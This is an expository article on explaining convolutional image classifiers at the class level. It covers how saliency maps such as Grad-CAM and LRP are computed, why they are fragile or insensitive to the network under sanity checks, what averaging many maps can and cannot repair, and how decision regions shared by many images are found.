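# Class-level explanations of convolutional image classifiers: summarising many saliency maps and testing the result

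## What a saliency map shows, and what a class-level explanation adds

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "ship", "horse" or "aeroplane". The convolutional neural network (CNN) became the dominant kind in the 2010s. In the yearly ImageNet contest, teams competed on the same 1,000 classes, and a program made an error when an image's true class was missing from its five best guesses. The winner's error rate fell from 16.4% in 2012, when a CNN first won, to 2.25% in 2017 (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A CNN of this kind contains millions of learned weights, almost none of which means anything on its own. Its accuracy measures how often it is right but doesn't show which parts of a picture led to the answer.

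A saliency map, or heat map, is an image-sized grid of scores meant to show how much each pixel or region contributed to one prediction. A class-level explanation describes how the network recognises a class, and is meant to hold for many images. Most methods for explaining a class start from the same quantities as saliency maps, so it helps to know how the network turns an image into a prediction and how a map is computed from that process.

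### From image to predicted class

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across all three grids together. At each position, the filter multiplies the numbers it covers by a set of learned weights and adds up the products. A 3 by 3 filter covers all three grids, so it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, whatever the size of the image. The sums form a new grid, with high values where the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge at a certain angle. A layer has many filters, each of which produces one grid, called a channel. The stack of channels is the layer's feature map. Because each filter uses the same weights at every position, it can detect a pattern anywhere in the image, even if the network learned that pattern from examples in one corner.

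Most CNNs then replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU, and periodically shrink the grids by pooling. A 2 by 2 max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each block of four neighbours, which halves the height and width. After several rounds the channels are coarse, but their values respond to larger and more meaningful things, such as parts of objects. In VGG, a widely used network from the mid-2010s, the last convolutional layer's grids are 14 by 14 cells (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016, *Grad-CAM*).

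Fully connected layers come next. Each of their outputs depends on every cell of every channel, so the spatial layout is lost. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lam, Chu and colleagues, 2021) writes $\psi(x)$ for the final feature map of an image $x$, $G$ for the function the fully connected layers compute, and $F(x) = G(\psi(x))$ for the vector of scores. This split is convenient because $\psi(x)$ records what the network found and roughly where, and $G$ turns those findings into class scores. Many networks have a simpler $G$ than VGG does. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) notes that modern image classifiers widely use global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its mean before the final classification.

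A last step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one: $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_{k} e^{S_k}$, where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$. Explanation methods usually use the scores instead of the probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the probability of "ship" can rise just because the score of "aeroplane" falls, whereas an explanation of "ship" should be about ships.

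### Three ways of making a saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A CNN's score is not linear, but a weighted sum approximates it close to a particular image $I_0$, with weights equal to the derivatives $w = \partial S_c / \partial I$ at $I_0$. One backward pass through the network computes them all. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and the map uses the largest in absolute value. Bright pixels in an input-gradient map are the ones where a small change would affect the score most.

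Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last, where Selvaraju and colleagues expected the best compromise between meaningful features and a surviving sense of place. Write $A^k$ for channel $k$ of the feature map and $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ before softmax. The method averages the gradient of the score over all $Z$ cells of each channel, which gives the channel one weight:

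$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Two channels of 2 by 2 cells are enough to do this by hand. Suppose the activations are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

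and the gradients of the "ship" score with respect to them are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & -0.8 \\ -0.6 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The averages are 0.5 and −0.5, so channel 1 speaks for "ship" and channel 2 against it. The weighted sum and its ReLU are

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.5\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1.5 \\ 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

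Most of the heat is in the top left cell, and a little is below it. Smooth interpolation between cells enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which gives the map that people look at.

In this example, ReLU removed the evidence against "ship" in the right-hand column. Selvaraju and colleagues included ReLU on purpose, because negative cells probably belong to other classes and the maps located objects worse without it. Averaging the gradients also gives every cell of a channel the same weight, although the gradient in the top left of channel 1 was four times that in the bottom right. The map is also coarse. On a 224 by 224 image, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. If a network has global average pooling followed by a single linear layer, the averaged gradients are proportional to that layer's weights, and Grad-CAM reduces to an older method, class activation mapping.

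Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shares out the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the whole score at the output and pass it back layer by layer, under the condition that each layer's relevances add up to the same total. A neuron hands its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

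$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{h} z_{hj}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, typically the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight connecting the two. At the input layer, the pixel relevances sum to the class score. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

Suppose a neuron has relevance 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1. The contributions sum to 2, so the inputs receive 15 and −5, which add up to 10. Had the contributions been 3 and −2.9, the shares would have been 300 and −290. LRP has several variants because shares can become this large when contributions nearly cancel. One variant counts only positive contributions and would give the first input all 10 in both cases. Both methods preserve the total, but their maps differ. Bach and colleagues stated that a decomposition that sums correctly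 is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. Their counterexample divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, so every pixel of a picture classified as a ship counts as evidence for a ship, including those that contributed negatively.

An input gradient and an LRP map also measure different things, as Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) stress in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Consider a score of $2x_1 + 5x_2$ for an image whose two pixels have the values 3 and 0. The gradient ranks the second pixel higher (5 against 2), because changing that pixel would affect the score more. A decomposition such as LRP gives the first pixel the entire score of 6, because the second contributed nothing. Both are correct, but a reader who confuses them will be misled.

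### From one prediction to a class

All three maps explain one prediction. How much they reveal about a class depends on whether the network treats the members of the class alike, and Lapuschkin and colleagues show that it does not always do so. In their heat maps of a deep network's predictions, the best indicator is the wheelhouse for some ships and the sails or the bow for others. Someone who saw only the map of a ferry might wrongly conclude that the network recognises all ships, including yachts, by their wheelhouses.

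Averaging the saliency maps fails to explain the ship class, because the average no longer shows the wheelhouse, sails and bow that individual maps highlight. Its most salient region is the centre of the image, presumably because photographers put ships there.

Averages work better for simpler models. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare the ship example with two classifiers of iris flowers. A linear one relies on sepal width for every flower, so a single list of important features describes it completely. A nonlinear one uses different combinations of sepal width and length for different flowers, so no single list can describe it. Averaging over photographs has a further problem, because the same pixel can show sail in one photograph of a ship and sky in the next. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) does propose an average as a global saliency map. It takes the squared derivative of the output with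 respect to each input position and averages it over the training set. The map shows which positions a model consistently relies on, which is informative when each position always holds the same thing, as in a table of measurements or a set of carefully aligned scans.

Simonyan and colleagues used another way to represent a class without relying on a single photograph. They started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels until the score of a chosen class was high, with a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting image blends different aspects of the class's appearance and does not show which of them determined the classification of any real photograph.

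Neither the average nor the synthetic picture shows which images a cue counted in. A network's decision logic is the rule by which it turns features into a class, and one class may have several such rules. A useful account of "ship" would separate the rule based on wheelhouses from the rule based on sails and show which images fall under each. Lam and colleagues define a representative interpretation as an explanation of one image that reveals a decision logic common to that image and many others. The others come from a pool of reference images, which need no labels because the network's predictions sort them into classes.

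### Four properties of an explanation

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network uses, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, along with their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. An example in Birchfield's lecture notes shows that a faithful explanation can be implausible (he wrote the notes largely with an AI model, so the exact figures deserve some caution). He put a small white square in the top left corner of every training picture of a car and trained a small CNN to tell cars from cats. The network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on clean ones. On every marked image, the Grad-CAM map peaked inside the square, correctly showing what the network relied on, even though a white square is an absurd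 reason to answer "car".

Explanations can also become more plausible without the network relying any less on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the class in the training data but does not define it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found this in a controlled study of training methods that use explanations to guide what a network learns.

The representativeness of an explanation is the number of reference images to which it applies. The coverage of a set of explanations is the share of reference images to which at least one of them applies. Suppose a network has recognised 100 reference images as ships, 50 by the wheelhouse, 30 by the sails and 20 by the bow. The wheelhouse explanation has a representativeness of 50, and together with the sails explanation it gives a coverage of 80%. A separate saliency map for each image would give a coverage of 100%, but each map would have a representativeness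 of one, and the reader would have 100 maps to look through. The criterion for whether an explanation applies varies between methods, so their figures are hard to compare.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly, or between similar images. Lam and colleagues object to explanations of single images because they are highly sensitive to noise in the image and so carry over badly to new ones. But stability alone is easy to achieve. The explanation "The network looks at the centre" is the same for all 100 ships, and it is close to useless as an account of what the network uses. A faithful explanation may also be unstable. If a slight change of background makes the network switch from using the sails to using the bow, a faithful explanation has to change too.

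Of the four, faithfulness is the hardest to measure, because there is no record of the network's real reasons to compare an explanation with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, argues that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions. One family of proxies hides the pixels that a map marks as important and measures how far the score falls. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how two established proxies can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite order, in which case the choice of proxy partly determines which explanation is judged more faithful.

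Researchers have built class-level explanations in four main ways. Lam and colleagues search for a decision region, a part of feature space with flat boundaries that contains as many reference images of the predicted class as possible and few or none of any other class, and then draw those boundaries as heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute heat maps for a whole dataset and cluster them, so that each cluster suggests one strategy the network uses. When the parts of an image have names, such as hull, sail and sky, researchers can add up the saliency inside each part and compare the totals across the class. Concept and prototype methods describe the class by properties that the network's features encode, such as stripes, or by a few typical examples.

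## Why one saliency map is a poor guide to how the network decides

All four approaches start from the network's response to individual images, and several use gradients or saliency maps directly, so a fault in the maps can carry over into the explanation of the class. Combining many maps tends to cancel faults that differ from image to image, but it doesn't remove faults that are the same on every image.

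### Small changes to the image

In a toy network, the "ship" score is the larger of two numbers, $S = \max(a, b)$, where $a$ is the evidence for a wheelhouse and $b$ the evidence for sails. A ReLU network can compute this exactly, as $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. In a photograph with $a = 1.00$ and $b = 0.99$, the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the wheelhouse gets all the importance. If slight noise swaps the two values, the score stays at 1.00, but the sails get all the importance.

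Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested how much saliency maps change when the image changes slightly. They took 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small CNN, classified correctly, and added or subtracted the same small amount at every pixel, choosing the sign at random. They then compared the maps before and after for the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image (often a black one) to the real image, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT is a relative of LRP that also uses a reference image. With changes of size 8, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 scale, the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods.

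That is a large change, but the maps were still related, since two random choices of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would overlap by only about 2%. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mainly disturbed small pockets. A reader may miss the difference when glancing at a blurred heat map but will notice it when drawing conclusions from the exact top pixels.

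Deliberate changes to the images altered the maps far more. Ghorbani and colleagues modified each image in 300 small steps, each chosen to reduce the importance of the original top pixels or move the map's centre as much as possible. They kept every pixel within the same limit, and the predicted classes did not change. For a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but they could still manipulate it.

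Part of the reason is that an image has so many inputs. Suppose the score is $g(w^T x)$, a curved function $g$ of a single weighted sum. A small change $\delta$ to the image then alters every entry of the gradient by the same relative amount, approximately

$$\frac{w^T \delta \; g''(w^T x)}{g'(w^T x)}.$$

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs. If all the weights have the same size and their squares sum to one, random changes of size $\epsilon$ to each input mostly cancel, and $w^T\delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$. If the signs of the changes match the signs of the weights, $w^T\delta$ is $388\,\epsilon$. In this simple model, the matched changes would also shift the score, because it depends on the same weighted sum. In a deeper network, a change can affect the map much more than the score. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most changes the map was roughly perpendicular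 to the direction that most changes the score for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

An attacker can also choose what the new map will show. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took pairs of random ImageNet images and changed one until its map matched the map of the other. If $h$ is the explanation method, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output, they used gradient descent to minimise

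$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $x_{adv}$ is the altered image and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the output has to stay put. They did this for 100 images with each of six methods, including the input gradient, integrated gradients and LRP. The maps came to resemble their targets closely. VGG-16 kept its predicted class on every image, and its output vector typically moved by about a thousandth. In one case the new map consisted of readable text announcing that the explanation was manipulated. AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave comparable results. These are all networks of the 2010s, but the analysis of the cause covers ReLU networks in general.

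That analysis starts from the set of all images with the same score, which forms a surface in pixel space. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it turns quickly wherever the surface bends sharply. With ReLU, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, such as the line $a = b$ in the toy network. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with a rounded version called softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta x})$. They proved that the direction of the gradient can then change by at most a constant times $\beta$ times the distance travelled along the surface. With $\beta$ around one, this largely restored the original maps. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image (typically 10 to 50), had a similar effect. They also tried attacks designed to fool the smoothed maps, with much less success.

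SmoothGrad already summarises many maps, but they all come from one photograph. In the toy network, it would give the wheelhouse and the sails about half the importance each, before and after the swap. This describes the network better than either single map does, because either feature alone can sustain the score.

Ghorbani and colleagues note, however, that their maps were not wrong. The maps correctly measured the network's sensitivity at two different inputs, and that sensitivity had changed. Each map applies only to one exact grid of pixel values, so it is a mistake to read it as a fact about the photograph, let alone about ships.

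### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A map can also be stable because it depends little on what the network has learned. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier, so its output is the same whatever a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular methods produce maps that look very much like an edge detector's output. They proposed testing a method by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change a great deal.

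They ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose top five answers included the right class for 93.9% of test images. They randomised the network's weights block by block, starting at the output, until no learned weights remained after 17 steps. The input-gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, gave nearly the same map throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. In a separate example, a network trained to estimate bone age and one with random weights gave virtually indistinguishable Guided Backpropagation maps of a hand X-ray.

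In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the training labels instead of the weights. A network trained this way can memorise its examples, and each of theirs reached over 95% accuracy on them, but it does no better than chance on new images. When one of these networks classified a handwritten zero, the Guided Backpropagation map still assigned positive importance to most of the digit. The map looked like a sensible explanation even though the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

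In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks had been randomised, but the plus and minus signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to the method's multiplication by the image. A picture multiplied by random numbers is still recognisable, particularly if it has a black background, where every product is zero.

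Convolution can produce edges in a saliency map without any learning. In a network with one convolutional layer, a 3 by 3 filter and a final sum, the gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's fixed weights and on which of the nine surrounding filter positions are active. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but the pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge show up in the map. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

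Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the test's outcome depends on the pictures as well as on the explanation method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a good map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a good map of a random network may do the same. If the two maps are alike, the method may be insensitive to the network, or the picture may contain nothing else to highlight.

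So they built tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what an untrained network would produce. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In the example maps, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In another task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the right answer depended only on the photograph from a certain group of classes. After training on these pairs, a ResNet-18 was right about 77% of the time, and its map marked only the espresso. The maps of a network with random weights and of one without the extra training marked both photographs.

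A few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network altogether, which was Yona and Greenfeld's aim. But their evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. It also does not restore confidence in Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs, where the map may still fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is too weak to rank methods. Passing it shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it marks the right pixels.

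In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from two tests that ranked saliency methods in opposite orders. In the first, they blurred the 30 regions that each map rated highest, one after another, and measured how fast the prediction weakened. They used 1,000 images and three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP found regions that mattered more than those found by the input gradient and integrated gradients. In the second, the randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worst.

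Binder and colleagues offer two explanations. The first concerns SSIM, a common measure of how similar two maps are. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the variances are equal and $C_2$ is negligible, the factor is just the correlation. A method that ignores the network and draws fresh random noise every time has a correlation near zero, which is close to the best possible result in a test that rewards change. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their success in the test may come from that.

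The second explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful map should keep part of its shape. If the lower layers do not respond to a stretch of water, no weights above them can make the water affect the output. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one of two equal-sized groups of activations is at least ten times as strong as the other, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of giving the weaker group the larger positive contribution, according to a formula from Binder and colleagues. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores correlated strongly with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed.

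They therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomising the network changes the map at all. A method whose map never changes has a serious problem, but a larger change is not evidence of a better explanation.

Later studies have varied the test without settling the question. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied it to a method that explains how close together a network places two images, rather than a class score. Randomising layers cumulatively gave a correlation between the old and new maps at the fourth layer of 0.02 from the top down and −0.18 from the bottom up. Randomising only the fourth layer gave 0.92. The same method can therefore look excellent or poor depending on how the layers are randomised.

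Another version measures the relative rise in a map's entropy (how spread out and disordered it is) when the network becomes fully random, instead of comparing the maps directly. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses this measure for the classification of aerial and satellite scenes. If the entropy is 4 for the trained network and 5 for the random one, the result is 0.25. According to *REPEAT* (2024), a random network should yield a mostly random map, and a trained one a more focused map. Pure noise no longer does well, because its entropy is equally high for both networks and its result is zero. But the premise that a random network yields a mostly random map is doubtful for CNNs. In the one-layer example, a convolutional network with random weights responds to edges, so even a faithful map of it would have structure.

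### Several sufficient reasons in one picture

A single saliency map with one number per region can't distinguish a network for which either of two parts is enough from one that requires both. Suppose a photograph shows a ship with a wheelhouse and sails, and the evidence for each, $a$ and $b$, is 1. A network that computes $\max(a, b)$ and one that computes $\min(a, b)$ both give the photograph a score of 1. Any explanation method that divides the score between the two parts and treats them alike will assign 0.5 to each in both cases. But painting out the sails leaves the first network's score at 1 and reduces the second's to 0.

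*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) replaces the single map with a list of minimal sufficient explanations. Each is a set of image patches that keeps the class score above a threshold when the rest of the image is hidden, and removing any patch from the set drops the score below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.90. A ship's wheelhouse and hull alone score 0.93, its sails and bow alone score 0.91, and no single part reaches 0.90. Both pairs are then minimal sufficient explanations of the same prediction. All four parts together also pass the threshold, but they are not minimal.

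Finding every such set is a large search, because even a coarse grid of 7 by 7 patches has about 563 trillion subsets. The method therefore starts by using a saliency map to pick out the most relevant patches. Ten patches, for example, have only 1,023 non-empty subsets. It then runs a beam search, which builds up sets of patches step by step and keeps only a fixed number of candidates at each step. If the saliency map ranks the sails too low, the search never tests them. The list can be more complete than the map, but it covers only the patches selected from that map. Hiding most of a picture also produces images unlike any in the training data, so a low score may be partly due to the unfamiliar input.

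A collection of photographs can sometimes settle the question without hiding any part of an image. If the network gives high scores to ferries without sails, it cannot be computing $\min(a, b)$. If every reference image shows both parts, more images like them won't help, and only an intervention such as painting out the sails will reveal the rule.

A single map can miss a shortcut in the same way. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) note that a model may rely on a shortcut consistently without every explanation showing it. They cite a 2024 study by Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns and their own earlier work. The watermark on horse pictures, a well-known shortcut, appeared in only about a fifth of that class's training images, so a person who checks one horse picture will probably see one without it.

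### Different methods, different maps

The choice of method affects the map even when the network and the photograph are fixed, as the input gradient and LRP have already shown. Two methods based on gradients can disagree just as sharply. Suppose a score rises with the evidence $x$ for sails and levels off at 1, so that $S = \min(x, 1)$, and a photograph has $x = 2$. A small change in $x$ doesn't change the score, so the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input are both 0. Integrated gradients with a reference of $x = 0$ averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 gives 1, which is the whole score.

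The gradient assigns the sails no importance, while integrated gradients assigns them all of it. The gradient measures the effect of small changes to this photograph, and integrated gradients measures the difference between it and one without sails. This disagreement is not noise, because it recurs on every photograph with plenty of sail. Averaging the two methods would give 0.5, which measures neither effect. The result of integrated gradients also depends on the reference. With a reference of $x = 1$, a picture with fewer sails, it gives 0 as well.

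Agreement between saliency methods can also mislead. Hinns and Martens took 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, used a segmentation program to find named parts such as the eyes and ears, and ranked the parts by their average saliency in VGG-16. Six saliency methods produced largely similar rankings, but Hinns and Martens warn against reading much into this. A part that the program failed to find in a photograph went to the bottom of that photograph's ranking under all six methods. Parts that were easy to find therefore tended to rise in all six rankings, so some of the agreement came from the segmentation program.

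### What the gradient leaves open

Saliency maps also have a limit that no better way of computing gradients can remove. Hardly any of the possible grids of pixel values look like photographs, and researchers often picture the realistic ones as a thin surface within the space of all images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that one can extend a function defined on such a surface to the whole space and freely choose its derivatives perpendicular to the surface.

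Imagine images of two pixels that always have equal values. The realistic images then lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and these three functions agree on all of them:

| Score | Gradient | Gradient × input at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| $101x_1 - 100x_2$ | (101, −100) | (101, −100) |

Nobody could tell the three classifiers apart by their scores on realistic images, but one map attributes the score to the first pixel, another to the second, and the third shows the two pixels pushing strongly in opposite directions. The paper's title refers to a way of exploiting this. The owner of a biased classifier could retrain it so that its maps highlight something harmless while its scores on real data stay practically the same.

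The result assumes that realistic images form a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and it does not affect the derivatives along that surface. In the example, the part of each gradient that runs along the line is $(0.5, 0.5)$ for all three functions. A map restricted to realistic changes would therefore still be informative. But no one has an exact description of the surface for photographs, so such a map depends on a model of what photographs look like, and that model may have faults.

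### Which of these faults a summary can repair

Suppose a researcher measures how much importance the hull receives in each of many photographs of ships. Its true importance is always 0.30. Each map adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and every map also overstates the hull by 0.1. The noise in an average of $n$ maps has a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{n}$, and the overstatement does not depend on $n$:

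| Maps averaged | Remaining noise | Remaining bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.224 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. A hundred maps remove nine tenths of the noise and halve the total error. More maps barely reduce it further, but they make the answer look more certain. With 100 maps, the researcher would report about 0.40, give or take 0.02, and confidently rule out the true value of 0.30.

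The noise also has to be independent from map to map, which is doubtful when all the maps come from one network. If the noise in any two maps has a correlation of 0.1, the noise in an average of 100 maps is 0.066 rather than 0.02, and adding more maps can't reduce it below 0.063.

Averaging is most promising for the instability that Ghorbani and colleagues found under random noise, because random changes to different photographs are unlikely to shift the maps in the same way. The average must still be taken over parts such as the hull, not over pixel positions. If an attacker steers every map towards the same target, however, the maps share an error that averaging preserves.

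A large collection of maps can also reveal strategies that a single map misses. If the network relies on sails in 20% of its ship pictures, there is an 80% chance that a randomly chosen picture is not one of them, and about a 1% chance that none of 20 pictures are. If the maps reveal the sails in only half of the pictures where they matter, the chance that none of 20 maps shows them rises to 12%, but with 50 maps it falls to 0.5%. The researcher has to examine the maps separately, at least at first, because averaging them can hide a strategy. Sails with an importance of 0.5 in a fifth of the pictures and none in the rest have an average importance of 0.1, which is easy to overlook. Sorting the pictures by appearance may not solve this because, as Lam and colleagues point out, images that look alike can still owe their predictions to different decision logics.

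Sorting or averaging saliency maps does not help when the method makes the same error on every image. If Guided Backpropagation highlights the edges of each ship whatever the network has learned, a summary of a thousand such maps shows only the edges of ships. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of each function is the same at every point, so its average over a million images is as misleading as a single map. A researcher can test whether a method ignores what the network has learned by building the class-level explanation twice, once for the trained network and once for a copy with random weights. If the two explanations are the same, they reflect the photographs rather than what the network has learned.

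## Finding a decision region that many images share

Lam and colleagues group photographs by the decision region they share rather than by appearance. The flat sides of that region are the explanation, so the method depends on where those sides come from.

### A ReLU network as a set of linear classifiers

A ReLU unit either passes its input through unchanged (on) or outputs zero (off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the fully connected layers only multiply and add, so they reduce to one linear formula, $G(t) = At + c$, where $t$ is a feature map and the matrix $A$ and vector $c$ depend on the pattern.

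Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, worked this out for whole networks, from the pixels to the class scores, and called their method OpenBox. With the rest of the pattern fixed, a unit is on when a linear function of the input is positive. All inputs with the same pattern therefore lie in a convex polytope, a region with flat faces and no dents. The network is exactly equivalent to a collection of linear classifiers, each valid only inside its own polytope.

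Each additional hidden unit doubles the number of possible patterns, but real data produce only some of them. One network that Chu and colleagues studied had 22 hidden units, which allow about 4.2 million patterns, but its 20,000 training points produced 266. Another network, which told pictures of ankle boots from bags, had 10 hidden units and used 78 of 1,024 possible patterns.

An OpenBox explanation is exact but applies to few images. Even in these tiny networks, only about half of the test images had the same explanation as their nearest neighbour. Lam and colleagues used VGG-19, which has 8,192 hidden units in its fully connected layers alone, so two photographs will rarely share a polytope. Lam and colleagues therefore wanted larger regions, each made by merging many polytopes in which the network predicts the same class.

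### One boundary from each image

The sides of these regions come from a formula that Lam and colleagues derive from OpenBox. Write $\Delta G(t)$ for the gap between the two highest class scores at the feature map $t$. Each image $x$ then yields one hyperplane, the set of points where $\langle W, t\rangle + b = 0$, with

$$W = \frac{\partial\, \Delta G(t)}{\partial t}\Big|_{t=\psi(x)}, \qquad b = \Delta G(\psi(x)) - \langle W, \psi(x)\rangle.$$

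The brackets $\langle W, t\rangle$ denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two grids. If classes $i$ and $j$ have the highest scores, the gap between those scores inside the image's polytope is $(A_i - A_j)t + (c_i - c_j)$, where $A_i$ is the row of $A$ for class $i$. Its gradient $A_i - A_j$ and offset $c_i - c_j$ are the $W$ and $b$ of the formula. Computing them takes only a forward and a backward pass through the layers. The hyperplane is where the two scores would be equal if the image's local formula held everywhere.

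Suppose a network classifies a picture as a ship if either the wheelhouse evidence $u$ or the sail evidence $v$ exceeds 1. The gap, its "ship" score minus its "other" score, is $\max(u, v) - 1$. A ferry at $u = 2$, $v = 0$ has a gap of 1. Only $u$ affects the gap near this point, so $W = (1, 0)$ and $b = 1 - 2 = -1$, and the ferry's boundary is the line $u = 1$. For a yacht at $u = 0$, $v = 2$, the boundary is the line $v = 1$.

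### What the region should contain

Lam and colleagues write $P(x)$ for the chosen set of boundaries and also for the region they enclose. Each boundary cuts the space in two, and the region keeps the side on which the input image lies. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all the network's linear boundaries, $R$ the set of reference images and $D(x)$ the reference images that the network assigns to a different class from $x$, the goal is

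$$\max_{P(x) \subseteq \mathcal{P}} |P(x) \cap R| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |P(x) \cap D(x)| = 0.$$

The vertical bars count images, so the quantity to maximise is the explanation's representativeness. Adding a boundary can only shrink the region. With no boundaries, the region is the whole space and contains every class, but too many boundaries may leave little in it besides the input image.

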